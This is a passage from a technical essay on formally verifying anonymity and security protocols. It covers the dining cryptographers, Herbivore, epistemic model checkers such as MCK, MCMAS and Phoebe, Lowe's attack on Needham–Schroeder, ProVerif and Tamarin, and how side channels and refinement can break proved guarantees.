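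They then checked whether participants always detect a conflict by the end of the protocol. This was a natural reading of what Herbivore's designers had written, that a collision between an even number of senders shows up in the reservation phase and one between an odd number in the transmission phase. MCK found a counterexample in which all three participants request slot 2 and all want to send a 1. The reservation result is 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1, which looks like a single request, and the transmission result is also 1, so none of them can tell this from having the slot to herself.

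Chaum had already noted that an odd number of identical messages can collide undetected. Herbivore adds a checksum that reveals most other collisions, but it can't reveal a collision of three identical messages, because their checksums are also identical.

The next question was when a participant knows that a reserved slot has only one user, and counterexamples played a larger part in answering it. The first guess was that she knows this when at least one other slot is reserved too. MCK returned a run in which cryptographers 0 and 2 both request slot 3 and cryptographer 1 requests slot 1. The reservation results are 1, 0, 0, so only slot 1 appears reserved. But cryptographer 0 knows that her own request collided with another, which leaves only one person who could have requested slot 1. She therefore knows that slot 1 has no conflict.

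A second counterexample concerned participants who request nothing. At most two others can have requested any slot, and two requests would cancel out, so a result of 1 means that exactly one of them requested it. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden added both cases to their test, and MCK accepted it.

The most surprising counterexample was a collision that still carries information. All three participants request slot 1, with messages 1, 1 and 0, and the transmission result is 0. Cryptographer 0 sent a 1 and sees a 0, so she can tell that all three collided. If the other two had sent the same bit, their bits would have cancelled and the result would have been 1, so she knows that one of them sent a 0 and the other a 1, though not which. The first test for receiving a bit missed this because it treated collisions as noise.

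Checking the protocol also showed that a lone sender never knows that her message has arrived. Suppose only cryptographer 0 uses a slot, and sends a 1. The other two receive the bit and know that somebody else sent it. But cryptographer 0 cannot rule out the three-way collision described above, in which each of the others would also think herself the only sender. With three participants, a sender can be certain only if at least two slots are reserved. In practice she might still be very confident, because a three-way collision is unlikely.

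The protocol passed Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden's anonymity check, which required that a participant either knows that all the others have the same message or does not know the message of any particular one of them. They allowed the first case because the stricter requirement that nobody learns another participant's message fails when everyone broadcasts the same bit, just as a unanimous vote reveals every ballot.

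These tests depend on assumptions about who might send. They can change if, for example, everyone knows in advance that all three participants will send something, as in a referendum.

### Replacing a round with its outcome

Some of these checks took hours, so Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010), in *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols*, replaced each round with a simpler one that has no coins or individual announcements. In the simpler round, the participants privately send their bits to a trusted third party, who announces their XOR.

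They prove that the replacement preserves the truth of every formula built from "and", "not" and K_i, however deeply nested, as long as the formula does not mention the coins or other inner workings of a round. The result holds for programs that use any number of rounds, with other actions in between.

The proof relies on a *bisimulation*, a way of matching the states of two models. Matched states must agree on the basic facts, and if a participant considers another state possible in one model, she must consider a matching state possible in the other. She therefore knows the same things in both models, including things about other people's knowledge.

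The difficult step is the one from the simple model to the full one. If a participant in the simple model considers it possible that the others sent different bits with the same XOR, the proof must show that this remains possible in the full model, where she has also seen her own coins and heard every announcement. This requires values for the hidden coins that would produce the same announcements from those different bits. When the participants sit around a table, such values always exist. In the original dinner, flipping the coin c12 is enough.

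The paper states this step too generally, for any pattern of shared coins. Suppose three people sit in a line, and the one in the middle shares a coin with each of the others. She sees both coins, so she can work out the other two people's bits from their announcements, but a trusted third party would have told her only the XOR. The theorem holds only if coins she cannot see link the other participants to each other.

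It also covers only what individual diners know. Diners who collude, such as two sitting opposite each other at a table of four, can learn more when the protocol uses real coins than when a third party announces the XOR.

The time saved was large. For the final version of the two-phase protocol, checking anonymity took:

| Participants | Full rounds (seconds) | Simplified rounds (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
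| 3 | 7,400 | 18 |
| 4 | out of memory | 252 |
| 5 | out of memory | 1,998 |

The theorem also makes the tests easier to guess. Since the simple model has no coins, a correct test can be written using only the results of the rounds and what the participant knew at the start.

With four and five participants, the conditions for knowing that a slot is free of conflict became more intricate. There are as many slots as participants, and z is the number of reservation results that are 0:

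- If z is 0 or 1, everyone knows that no slot has a conflict, and this is common knowledge.
- If z is 2, a participant who requested nothing also knows it.
- If z is 2 or 3, a participant whose own request collided knows that all the other slots are free of conflict.

All three follow from counting people. If z is 1 and there are five participants, four slots show a 1, so at least four people requested them. If the fifth had also requested a slot, one of the results would be different.

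As a result, participants can know different things about the same slot. Suppose there are four participants. The first requests slot 4, the third requests slot 1, and the second and fourth both request slot 3. The reservation results for slots 1 to 4 are 1, 0, 0, 1. The second participant sees that her own request collided, so she knows that slots 1 and 4 are free of conflict. The first participant does not know this, because the other three might all have requested slot 1 to send the same bit.

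These conditions are also a reason not to use the conservative version of the protocol. A participant who waited until she knew her slot was free would send only when nearly everyone else was also sending and they all happened to choose different slots.

The larger models also showed another way for a sender to know that her bit has arrived. If two reserved slots carry the same bit as hers, every participant receives that bit from a slot other than her own. MCK confirmed the tests for three, four and five participants, and Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden conjecture that they work for any number.

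### Adding probabilities

Huang and colleagues checked four of the probabilistic definitions of anonymity on the dining cryptographers protocol with four diners. They varied the bias of the coins and how likely cryptographer 1 was to pay compared with each of the other possible payers. For possible innocence, they required that an observer assign a probability of at most 0.9 to the real payer having paid.

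| Coins | Cryptographer 1 is | Definitions that hold |
|---|---|---|
| fair | as likely to pay as the others | all four |
| fair | twice as likely | possible innocence, probable innocence, conditional anonymity |
| fair | three times as likely | possible innocence, conditional anonymity |
| fair | 19 times as likely | conditional anonymity |
| biased 3:1 | as likely as the others | possible innocence |
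| biased 11:1 | as likely as the others | none |

We can check these verdicts by hand. With fair coins, an observer who learns that one of her three colleagues paid keeps her original odds on which one it was. If cryptographer 1 is three times as likely to pay as each of the others, those odds are 3:1:1, and the observer assigns cryptographer 1 a probability of 0.6. This is too high for probable innocence but low enough for possible innocence. At 19:1:1, the probability is about 0.905, just above the limit for possible innocence.

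Being beyond suspicion is the most fragile property in the table, since it fails as soon as one diner is more likely than the others to have paid. These results are consistent with Chaum's proof for fair coins. The check is useful because it gives designers exact limits for coins that are slightly biased.

Huang and colleagues also checked Ron Rivest's oblivious transfer protocol, in which Bob secretly picks one of Alice's two messages, m0 or m1. Before they start, a trusted helper gives Alice two random strings, r0 and r1. He gives Bob a random bit d and only one of the strings, r_d. The protocol then has three steps:

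1. Bob sends e = c ⊕ d, where c is 0 or 1 depending on which message he wants.
2. Alice sends f0 = m0 ⊕ r_e and f1 = m1 ⊕ r_(1−e).
3. Bob computes f_c ⊕ r_d, which is the message he wanted.

Suppose Bob wants m1 and has d = 0, so he holds r0 and sends e = 1. Alice sends m0 ⊕ r1 and m1 ⊕ r0. Bob can use r0 to recover m1 from the second, but he learns nothing about m0 from the first because he does not have r1. Alice learns nothing about his choice from e, because d is random and she has not seen it.

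MCK confirmed that Bob is certain to have received the message he asked for and that Alice considers Bob's two possible choices equally likely. It also confirmed that if Bob chose m1, he considers all candidates for m0 equally likely except m1 itself, which is excluded because the two messages differ in the model. These checks covered messages of up to 35 bits and found no flaws in Rivest's design.

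### Any number of diners

Checking the protocol for three, four and five diners does not prove that it is anonymous for six. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification*, used a program that finds a single proof of anonymity for all groups of three or more diners.

One check compares the protocol with a reference system that is anonymous by construction. The reference system takes the observer's own bit, her two coins and the XOR of everyone's bits, and picks the announcements at random from all those that fit. Suppose cryptographer 0 did not pay, both her coins show 1, and one of her two colleagues paid. Her own announcement is 0 and the number of 1s announced must be odd, so the reference system picks 0, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0 with equal probability. The real protocol produces the same two results with equal probability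 whichever colleague paid, because the coin she cannot see is fair.

To prove this for all sizes, the program looks for a *probabilistic bisimulation*, a grouping of the two systems' states in which, for any action, states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group. Hong and colleagues write the bits of a table of n diners as a string of length n. A single finite automaton, a simple machine that reads strings one symbol at a time, can then describe the grouping for every n.

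The program learns the automaton from examples, computing exact bisimulations for small tables and using them to propose an automaton. A separate tool, MONA, then checks the proposal for all sizes. If the check fails, it produces a pair of states that shows what is wrong, and the program tries again. Bad generalisation in the learning step can't make the final result unsound, because a proposal counts as a proof only if it passes MONA's check.

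For one-bit secrets, the program found an automaton with 13 states in five seconds on a laptop. For secrets of any length, it took 20 seconds. It verified a related protocol, in which participants compute the sum of their grades without revealing them, in 27 seconds for any number of participants and any range of grades.

The proof covers any combination of secret bits, including those where more than one diner paid. The observer may choose her own coins however she likes, but the other coins must be fair, everyone must follow the rules, and the observer must work alone. The method also needs a system that finite automata can describe and whose probabilities are all multiples of some fixed amount, as they are with fair coins. The general problem is undecidable, and the learning procedure can fail to find a proof even when a suitable one exists.

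Chaum had already shown that the protocol preserves anonymity for any number of participants, so the new result is that a program found the proof without help. Hong and colleagues' proof also covers only one run of the protocol, so it does not show whether Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden's tests for reserving slots and receiving messages work for more than five participants. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden expected that somebody would have to prove this by hand, unless model checking could be extended by induction.

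## What has checking key exchange and privacy protocols shown?

The observer in the dining cryptographers protocol only listens, but a key-exchange protocol must also withstand an attacker who forges and redirects messages. Including this attacker makes the model much larger, because the attacker may send any message it can build at each step. In *LDYIS*, Lomuscio and Penczek (2008) reported verifying the dining cryptographers protocol and TESLA, a protocol for authenticating broadcasts. They found that with a full symbolic attacker, the number of states would soon exceed what any model checker could handle.

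In *Automatic Verification of Temporal-Epistemic Properties of Cryptographic Protocols*, Boureanu, Cohen and Lomuscio kept this attacker but limited the number of sessions, the length of messages and the supply of keys and random numbers. Their compiler, PD2IS, translates a protocol written in CAPSL (Common Authentication Protocol Specification Language) into the interpreted system and formulas that MCMAS takes as input. In earlier epistemic analyses, someone had to write a new model by hand for each protocol.

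### From messages to local states

The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol of 1978 is meant to convince Alice and Bob that they are talking to each other, and to leave them with two shared secret nonces, Na and Nb:

1. Alice encrypts her name and Na with Bob's public key and sends them to him.
2. Bob encrypts Na and Nb with Alice's public key and sends them back.
3. Alice encrypts Nb with Bob's public key and returns it.

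Only Bob can read the first message, so Alice takes the return of Na as evidence that he is there. Bob relies on the return of Nb in the same way.

The CAPSL file lists the variables, what each party has at the start, the messages and the goals. PD2IS turns each role in each session into a separate agent, so if Alice starts one session and answers in another, two agents share her name and keys. An agent's local state is a step counter and the values it has so far. After the first message, Alice's agent has A = alice, B = bob, Na = r1, her own private key and Bob's public key, while Nb is still empty.

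Suppose a message containing r1 and r2 now arrives, encrypted with Alice's public key. The agent checks whether r1 matches its own Na. If it does, the agent stores r2 as Nb and moves to the next step. If not, it ignores the message.

The attacker is the environment of the interpreted system. Its local state contains a set X of data and a list of the actions it has observed. It intercepts every message and adds it to X, along with everything it can then derive or build. It can send any message in X. MCMAS compares only current local states, but this attacker forgets nothing because its local state lists past actions.

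A nonce is secret if no unintended party has it. For the attacker, this is a question of derivability. For authentication, Boureanu (2011), in *Model Checking Security Protocols*, her doctoral thesis, requires the two sides to agree on certain values. For an agent i in Bob's role, the requirement is

AG(i.Step = 3 ⇒ ⋁_j (i.A = j.A ∧ i.B = j.B ∧ i.Na = j.Na))

where AG means "in every state that the system can reach" and j ranges over the other agents. Whenever Bob has finished, some other agent must have the same two names and the same Na.

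MCMAS finds that this fails. Suppose that Alice starts a session with Greg, whom she trusts but who is the attacker:

1. Greg decrypts Alice's first message, encrypts the contents with Bob's public key and sends them to Bob.
2. Bob replies to Alice. Greg cannot read the reply, but he passes it on to her.
3. Alice returns Nb to Greg, encrypted with his public key. Greg decrypts it, encrypts it for Bob and sends it on.

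Bob has now finished a session that he thinks was with Alice, and Greg has both nonces. Alice's agent has the same Na as Bob's, but its value for B is greg. The attack violates the formula only because the formula includes i.B = j.B. If the formula had required agreement only on Alice's name and Na, this run would have satisfied it.

Gavin Lowe published this attack in 1995, seventeen years after the protocol appeared.

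### What the compiled models showed

Boureanu, Cohen and Lomuscio tested ten protocols from the Clark-Jacob and SPORE collections, counting two versions of the KSL protocol separately. They generated scenarios with up to three agents per role and checked them one by one until they found an attack or ran out of scenarios.

| Protocol | Goals for which MCMAS found an attack | Total time (seconds) |
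|---|---|---|
| Five ISO authentication protocols | none | 23 to 80 |
| The same five, if the attacker can learn keys | 1 to 4 each | 2 to 13 |
| Andrew Secure RPC | 2 | 60 |
| Needham–Schroeder public key | 1 | 19 |
| Wide Mouth Frog | 1 | 56 |
| KSL, two versions | 1 each | 55 and 170 |

For Needham–Schroeder, MCMAS checked 19 scenarios, taking about a second on each, before it found Lowe's attack. The attacks on Andrew Secure RPC, Wide Mouth Frog and KSL were already known, too, so finding them again mainly showed that the compiler worked. Boureanu reports some new attacks on the ISO protocols that work after a long-term key has leaked, a situation that other attack-finding methods usually leave out.

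These times are short because each scenario fixes who talks to whom and restricts what data the attacker can use. The scenario for Lowe's attack has 39 reachable states and takes one second to check. When Boureanu left the choice of partners open, the model had about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ reachable states and checking took 104 seconds, though MCMAS also checked 63 formulas instead of 10. She therefore describes the fixed scenarios as a way to find attacks and the open ones as a way to verify protocols. Even in the open ones, a finding of no attacks applies only to the chosen number of sessions.

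### When the knowledge operator matters

None of the attacks in the table required a formula about knowledge. CAPSL also allows goals such as "Bob knows that Alice has Na", which PD2IS translates as

AG(end(i) ⇒ K_i p)

Here i is an agent in Bob's role, end(i) means that i has completed its steps, and p means that an agent acting for i's supposed partner has the same Na as i.

This requirement is equivalent to AG(end(i) ⇒ p), although it looks stronger. The step counter and the values are part of i's local state, so if i has finished at one point, it has finished with the same values at every point it cannot distinguish from that one. If p is true whenever i finishes, then i knows p whenever it finishes. An ordinary tool that analyzes one execution at a time could therefore check this goal.

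The knowledge operator starts to matter when one participant has to know what another knows. One example is the goal that when Alice finishes, she knows that Bob knows that she has Na. The outer operator can be dropped as before, but the inner one remains because Bob may not have finished yet. To evaluate it, the checker has to compare Bob's local state with his local states in other executions.

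Checking Needham–Schroeder with MCMAS showed that both goals hold unless the attacker starts with the private key of someone others trust. An attacker with such a key can complete a session with Bob in that person's name without that person taking part. One of the ISO protocols meets the first goal but not the second, because it consists of a single message from Alice to Bob and she finishes without any sign that he has received it.

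Boureanu also used knowledge formulas to ask whether participants can notice an attack. In Lowe's attack, Bob alone sees nothing wrong. But if he and Alice compared their records, they would find the same two nonces and see that Alice thought she was talking to Greg. She writes this kind of requirement as

AG(attack ⇒ D_G attack)

where D_G stands for the pooled knowledge of the group G. Weaker versions require only that the group will find out later, or might. With another level of knowledge, one can ask whether the attacker would know that it had been detected. Such questions have practical uses, since people often keep a flawed protocol in service when replacing it would cost more than the attacks, for example if it is built into smart cards. An attacker who expects to be noticed may also decide not to try.

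### Any number of sessions

A check with three agents per role leaves open whether a fourth would make a new attack possible. No algorithm can answer this for all protocols. In 2016, Boureanu, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Security Properties in Unbounded Multiagent Systems*, identified a class for which checking a small system is enough. They rely on three conditions:

- Whoever receives a message can decrypt it completely, so nobody has to forward a ciphertext that she cannot open.
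- All agents in the same role follow the same template and are interchangeable.
- The goal has the form AG φ and treats all agents in a role alike. It cannot require, for example, that something eventually happens.

Under these conditions there is a *cutoff*, a number of agents per role at which the goal holds if and only if it holds for every larger system. The cutoff for each role is one more than the number of agents in that role that the goal refers to. The extra agent represents all the others, and the proof assumes the attacker has that agent's data from the start.

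For the two protocols they tested, the cutoff was two agents in each role. Their tool, MCMAS-S, again found Lowe's attack on Needham–Schroeder. This time the secrecy formula used a knowledge operator, ¬K_Intr, to state what the intruder must not know about Na, and that formula failed too. For Lowe's strengthened version of Andrew Secure RPC, MCMAS-S proved the authentication goal for any number of sessions. Each result took about five seconds. The method removes the most obvious weakness of the earlier work, but two small protocols are not much evidence of how widely it applies.

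### Phoebe and the privacy properties

A privacy goal usually requires that the attacker *not* know something, so we cannot remove the knowledge operator as we did for Bob, and the checker has to compare executions. Rajaona and Boureanu (2023), in *Expressing and verifying privacy properties with epistemic logic*, present Phoebe, a model checker they built for such goals. Phoebe has its own symbolic attacker, and it treats two states as alike to an agent if their messages match as far as the agent can open and compare them.

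Let by(x, a) mean that person a plays role A in session x. With I for the intruder, four of Phoebe's properties are:

| Property | Formula | What the intruder cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity, first version | ¬∃x ∃a K_I by(x, a) | attribute any particular session to a particular person |
| Anonymity, second version | ¬∃a K_I ∃x by(x, a) | establish that any particular person took part at all |
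| Weak unlinkability | ¬∃x,y K_I ∃a (by(x, a) ∧ by(y, a)) | pick out two sessions by the same person |
| Strong unlinkability | ¬K_I ∃x,y ∃a (by(x, a) ∧ by(y, a)) | establish that any two sessions are by the same person |

The two versions of unlinkability differ only in where K_I appears in the formula. Suppose three sessions have taken place and the intruder knows that only two people could have been involved. The intruder can then infer that at least two of the sessions belong to the same person, so strong unlinkability fails. But if the intruder cannot tell which two, weak unlinkability still holds.

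Phoebe also covers strong secrecy and the privacy of lists. The Private Authentication protocol of Abadi and Fournet lets Bob keep a list S_b of the people he is willing to talk to. If Alice contacts him and her key is on the list, he replies to her. If it isn't, he sends a decoy that only looks like a reply. Alice may find out whether she is on the list, but nobody else should learn this about her. Rajaona and Boureanu require that any participant x other than a and b satisfies

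¬K_x (a's key ∉ S_b)

This rules out knowing that a is missing from the list. A second formula, with ∈, is needed to rule out knowing that she is on it. The participant x may be honest, so the requirement also protects the list from people who follow the rules. Rajaona and Boureanu say that DeepSec, AKISS, Tamarin and ProVerif do not capture this goal.

Phoebe can check all of these properties automatically, and its developers have used it to check anonymity and unlinkability in several well-known protocols. But it handles only a bounded number of sessions, and it can be slow even for small protocols such as Basic Hash, in which a radio tag identifies itself by sending a random number and a hash of that number with its secret key. In *Can We Formally Verify Privacy Properties?*, a set of reading notes on Phoebe, chihchengliang reports that some Basic Hash cases took 51 minutes and mentions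 timeouts beyond them.

### ProVerif and Tamarin

ProVerif translates a protocol into logical clauses about what can follow from what, and Tamarin represents it as rules that rewrite a collection of facts. Neither tool computes knowledge by grouping executions. To check authentication, an analyst marks events in the protocol and asks, for example, whether Alice must have started a session with Bob whenever Bob finishes one with Alice. This check is enough to detect Lowe's attack.

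Neither tool limits the number of sessions, and both can prove that no attack exists however many are run. Boureanu, Kouvaros and Lomuscio are therefore too harsh when they write that the two halt only when they find an attack. But since the general problem is undecidable, both may run forever on some protocols, and ProVerif may also stop without a verdict.

To verify privacy, both tools check whether two systems are equivalent, but they usually check a restricted kind of equivalence, in which the systems have the same structure and differ only in some of their data. This can raise a false alarm when two systems are equivalent but not in this restricted sense. *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties* (2017) avoids some of these false alarms. It defines unlinkability by comparing the real system, where each person can take part in many sessions, with an ideal one, where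 each person takes part at most once. It then gives two conditions that ProVerif can check and that together guarantee unlinkability. Using these conditions, the tool UKano produced the first proofs of unlinkability for BAC and PACE, two electronic passport protocols, and found a new attack on LAK, a protocol for radio tags.

Phoebe can express more kinds of privacy directly, but UKano proves its results for any number of sessions. For a passport that someone will use hundreds of times, that proof is probably more useful than Phoebe's more expressive language.

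### Saying what the attacker may learn

Phoebe's user has to write a formula for each kind of fact that should stay hidden, and might forget one. *A Decision Procedure for Alpha-Beta Privacy for a Bounded Number of Transitions* (Fernet, Mödersheim and Viganò, 2024) instead has the analyst write a formula, α, for what the attacker is allowed to learn. A second formula, β, describes everything the attacker can infer from the protocol and the messages. Privacy fails if β rules out a possibility that α leaves open.

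For unlinkability between two sessions, α contains only the condition that the tags T1 and T2 belong to the set of tags. Privacy then fails if the attacker can infer that T1 = T2, that T1 is tag a, or even that T2 is not tag b. This resembles conditional anonymity, although α and β contain no probabilities here.

In another of their examples, a server chooses an agent x and an answer y, which is "yes" or "no", then encrypts the answer and sends it to x. α reveals only that x is an agent and y is one of the two answers. If the encryption is not randomised, an attacker can learn more by the same method that exposed the encrypted vote. The attacker encrypts "no" for every agent and compares the results with the server's message. A match reveals both x and y, and if nothing matches, the answer was "yes".

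Adding randomness stops this comparison, but the check still fails because a dishonest x can decrypt the message and learn that he was the recipient and what the answer was. He was supposed to learn this, so the analyst has to add it to α for dishonest recipients. Forgetting to add something to α causes a false alarm, whereas an analyst who forgets a formula in Phoebe may miss a leak.

Fernet and colleagues prove that their procedure always gives the right answer for a bounded number of transitions, without limiting the messages the attacker can build. Their tool, noname, has confirmed that Basic Hash is unlinkable, but also that past sessions become linkable if a tag's key leaks later, because an attacker with the key can recompute the hashes in old recordings and see which ones match. The method also covers Private Authentication, so the privacy of lists can be expressed without epistemic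 logic. α and β do not cover knowledge about knowledge, such as whether Alice knows that Bob has received her key.

### How good a precedent?

Protocol verification has been a success. Tudorache and colleagues found that the studies in their review used ProVerif and Tamarin to check authentication 38 times, confidentiality 35 times and privacy 31 times. Many of the case studies in the review concerned well-known protocols such as TLS, which secures web traffic, and Signal, which secures private messages. The review included only studies that used these two tools, so the counts don't measure how often people choose other tools. The tools have an active community. The Helmholtz Research Software Directory's *Tamarin Prover* page lists 78 contributors as of April 2026 and more than twelve years of continuous development.

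Epistemic model checkers have produced nothing comparable. Their results on key exchange come mostly from small textbook protocols with known flaws, and Phoebe is a proof of concept. Even their best-known example, the dining cryptographers, has limited practical importance because, as Halpern and O'Neill point out, protocols based on it have not been widely deployed.

"Successful precedent" is therefore a fair description of the idea that one can define a limit on an attacker's knowledge precisely and have a computer check it, but a much less fair one of epistemic model checking itself. At scale, researchers have mostly succeeded by replacing knowledge with something easier to compute, either derivability or a restricted form of equivalence. The epistemic definitions are still useful for judging whether such a replacement is adequate, as the anonymity formula about secret identifiers showed.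 Halpern and O'Neill likewise consider it worthwhile to formalise anonymity even where verification is impractical. Epistemic tools remain the more direct choice for checking what participants know of each other's knowledge, but so far they have worked only for small models.

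## Do the guarantees survive when a protocol becomes a program?

A model checker's proof applies to a model of the protocol, and the program people run may differ from that model. The program may show an attacker something the modeller left out, or drop behaviour that the design allowed. Either can reveal who paid for the dinner, even if the proof is correct.

### A payer who answers late

Suppose cryptographer 1 needs a moment to invert her answer, so she always announces it late if she has paid. We can add this to her program as a fourth instruction:

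```
coin_1 := rand
left_2 := coin_1
say_1  := paid_1 ⊕ coin_1 ⊕ left_1
late_1 := paid_1
```

Everyone at the table observes late_1. Take the evening when both of cryptographer 0's coins show 1 and the announcements are 0, 0, 1. She used to consider two runs possible, but the new bit separates them:

| Payer | c12 (hidden from 0) | Announcements | late_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cryptographer 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
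| cryptographer 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Cryptographer 0 now knows in the first run that cryptographer 1 paid (K_0 paid_1) and in the second that cryptographer 2 paid (K_0 paid_2), so she learns who paid even when the answer is on time. The same happens in all eight pairs of runs that she could not tell apart before. The anonymity formula for her, which was true in all 32 runs, now fails in the 16 where a colleague paid.

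Cryptographer 2 can also identify the payer every time. An outsider can do so only if the answer is late, because if it is on time, the payer could be either cryptographer 0 or cryptographer 2. Cryptographer 1 learns nothing from the bit, since she already knows whether she paid.

Real delays are less regular. If cryptographer 1 is late 90% of the time when she has paid and 10% of the time when she has not, both runs remain possible whatever the bit's value, and the formula holds again. But after a late answer, cryptographer 0 assigns a probability of 0.9 to cryptographer 1 having paid. As with the weighted coin, this violates only the probabilistic definitions.

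A checker that gets only the first three instructions will still report that the payer is anonymous, because late_1 is not part of anyone's local state. The proof covers only what the observation function lists. Security engineers call unintended sources of information like late_1 *side channels*. Other examples are the length of an encrypted message and the power a smart card draws while calculating.

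### Removing runs removes ignorance

A program can also lose anonymity without showing anyone an extra variable. The dinner's design lets each coin land either way. Suppose a programmer tosses one coin and uses the result for all three. This leaves only 8 of the original 32 possible runs and adds no new ones. Each diner's two coins are now equal and cancel out, so she announces 1 if she paid and 0 if she did not, and anyone listening can tell who paid.

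Programmers often settle choices that a design left open, which computer scientists call *refinement*. Refinement preserves safety properties because every run of the program is also a run of the design. If no run of the design reaches a bad state, no run of the program does either. *Sound Verification of Security Protocols* (2022) automatically translates a Tamarin model into a specification of what each role may send and receive. If the code for each role meets its specification, the program inherits every property of single executions proved for the model.

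Anonymity does not carry over in this way. Cryptographer 0's ignorance depends on an alternative run in which cryptographer 1 did not pay, and refinement may remove that run. Her knowledge about the payment does carry over. If she knows that a colleague paid, this is true in every run she considers possible, so it is still true after refinement removes some of those runs.

### When encryption can replace a private channel

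Some changes to a protocol preserve both what agents know and what they don't know. *Preservation of Epistemic Properties in Security Protocol Implementations* (van der Meyden and Wilke, 2007) studies protocols in which agents send messages over ideal private channels, which reveal nothing about a message to anyone but the recipient. At the dinner, a diner has such a channel when showing a coin to a neighbour behind a menu. On a computer network, a diner might instead encrypt the coin's value and broadcast it.

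They prove that every formula about the original variables holds in the encrypted version exactly when it holds in the ideal one. The encryption needed depends on the formula. Let E(k, m) be the encryption of message m with key k:

- For formulas without probabilities, the encryption must be *possibilistically secure*. For any messages m and m′ and any key k, there must be a key k′ such that E(k′, m′) = E(k, m), so that every ciphertext could have come from any message.
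- For formulas with probabilities, it must have *perfect secrecy*. With a randomly generated key, m′ must be as likely as m to produce the ciphertext E(k, m).

Suppose cryptographer 1 tosses a coin c12 and broadcasts c12 ⊕ k, where k is a secret bit she shares with cryptographer 2. If cryptographer 0 hears a 1, either the coin is 1 and k is 0, or the coin is 0 and k is 1. The encryption is therefore possibilistically secure, and if k is fair, also has perfect secrecy.

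But if k is 0 with probability 0.9, cryptographer 0 can be 90% confident that the coin matches what she heard. Although the coin is fair, her guess about which colleague paid can be as good as it would be with the weighted coin. The formulas without probabilities still hold, as the theorem implies.

The proof matches each state w of the encrypted version with a state r(w) of the ideal one. The same facts about the original variables must hold in both, and the probabilities must agree. Two further conditions concern what each agent can tell apart:

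- To preserve knowledge: if an agent cannot distinguish two states in the encrypted version, it cannot distinguish the matching states in the ideal version.
- To preserve ignorance: if an agent at r(w) considers a state w′ possible, then at w it must consider possible some state that matches w′.

Both the late answer and the reused coin violate the condition for preserving ignorance. Cryptographer 1's late answer lets cryptographer 0 tell the alternative run apart from the real one, while reusing a coin eliminates the alternative run. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden matched states in a similar way when they replaced a round of the protocol with its outcome, and they note that their result could be extended to probabilities too.

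The theorem lets a model checker analyse the smaller, ideal version of a protocol, but its conditions are demanding. The keys must first reach the right people, and the encrypted version still uses private channels to deliver them. Encryption therefore adds little to the dinner protocol, because two diners who already share a secret fair bit could use it as their coin. The theorem also assumes that the attacker only listens and cannot block or forge messages.

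Most importantly, the theorem does not cover most of the encryption people use. Each key decrypts a ciphertext to one message, so a ciphertext has at most as many possible messages as there are keys. With a 128-bit key, at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages of 1,000 bits could have produced a given ciphertext, so the ciphertext rules out nearly all of them. The one-time pad avoids this by using a key as long as the message. Van der Meyden and Wilke acknowledge that their kind of encryption is less realistic and that they do not take computing power into account.

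### Perfect cryptography is an assumption

For ordinary encryption, analysts usually rely on the symbolic attacker, who can open a message only with the right key. This assumes *perfect cryptography*, meaning the attacker cannot exploit a weakness in the encryption or signature scheme itself. The assumption may seem reasonable for years and then turn out to be false. If someone discovered an attack that halved the effective key strength of a signature scheme, a symbolic proof about a protocol that uses the scheme would not change, because the model does not represent key strength.

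### Conditions that cover many programs

We can look for a condition that guarantees ignorance in every program that meets it, instead of comparing one program with its design. *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security* (Chong and van der Meyden, 2014) starts from a diagram of a system's components, with arrows showing where information may flow. Its simplest example has two components, H (high security) and L (low security), and a single arrow from L to H.

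For each sequence of actions α, they define ta_L(α), the most that L is permitted to learn from it. H's actions do not count towards it. A system complies with the diagram if L's observation is the same after any two sequences with the same ta_L, and likewise for H. Their theorem then covers any fact p that could change if H had acted differently and L had acted the same:

M, α ⊨ ¬K_L p, for every compliant system M

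If H had acted differently, L's observations would have been the same, so L cannot know p. These alternative runs always exist because the model lets every component take any of its actions in any state. Nobody can remove them the way the programmer did by reusing a coin.

The result also holds when a designer splits a component into parts, provided that we treat the parts as a single observer. This observer can know more than the parts could work out by pooling their records afterwards. Suppose u acts and then v acts, neither seeing what the other does. A single observer covering both knows who acted first, but u and v cannot work this out later from their separate records. An analyst who wants to rule out collusion therefore has to decide whether the conspirators could have kept a joint record.

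Chong and van der Meyden write that no covert channel can violate the properties they prove. This is true in their model, but the model records consecutive identical observations as one, so L cannot tell a one-second wait from an hour-long one. If H's work slows down a processor that L also uses, a real user with a clock might learn that H is busy.

### Taking the model from the code

If a tool derives the model from the program, nobody has to describe the program's steps a second time. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, 2011) defines knowledge for a small programming language with assignments, conditions, loops and an instruction out(e), which publishes the value of e. Two moments in two executions look the same to the attacker if the program has published the same values up to each.

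A program keeps its secret inputs hidden if an attacker, who may know the public inputs, can never rule out any initial value of the secret ones. Balliu and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a form of *noninterference*, a standard requirement that secret inputs not affect public outputs.

The program `x := y; out(y)` reveals nothing secret if x is secret and y is public, but it publishes the secret if y is secret and x is public. We therefore can't tell from the code alone whether the program is safe.

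The logic can also specify when a program may reveal a secret. The formula G(C → ∀v L(h = v)), where G means "always" and L means "the attacker considers possible", requires that whenever C holds, the attacker considers every value of h possible. For a sealed-bid auction, C could be "bidding is still open", which would allow the program to publish the bids once bidding closes. In 2012 the same three researchers presented ENCoVer, a tool that applies this approach to Java programs.

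Balliu and colleagues state that their definition ignores lower-level features of compilers and run-time systems. It also treats two executions as alike if they publish the same values at different speeds:

```
x := 0
while x < h do x := x + 1
out(1)
```

This program publishes 1 whatever the value of h, so by their definition it keeps h secret. But it takes longer when h is larger, so an attacker who times it could estimate h.

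### Turning knowledge into a question for a solver

Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2024), in *An SMT-based Approach to the Verification of Knowledge-Based Programs*, translate questions about knowledge into ordinary first-order logic. They then pass the result to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Suppose an agent A sees x, but not the secret bit h or the bit r:

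```
new r
x := h ⊕ r
x := r
```

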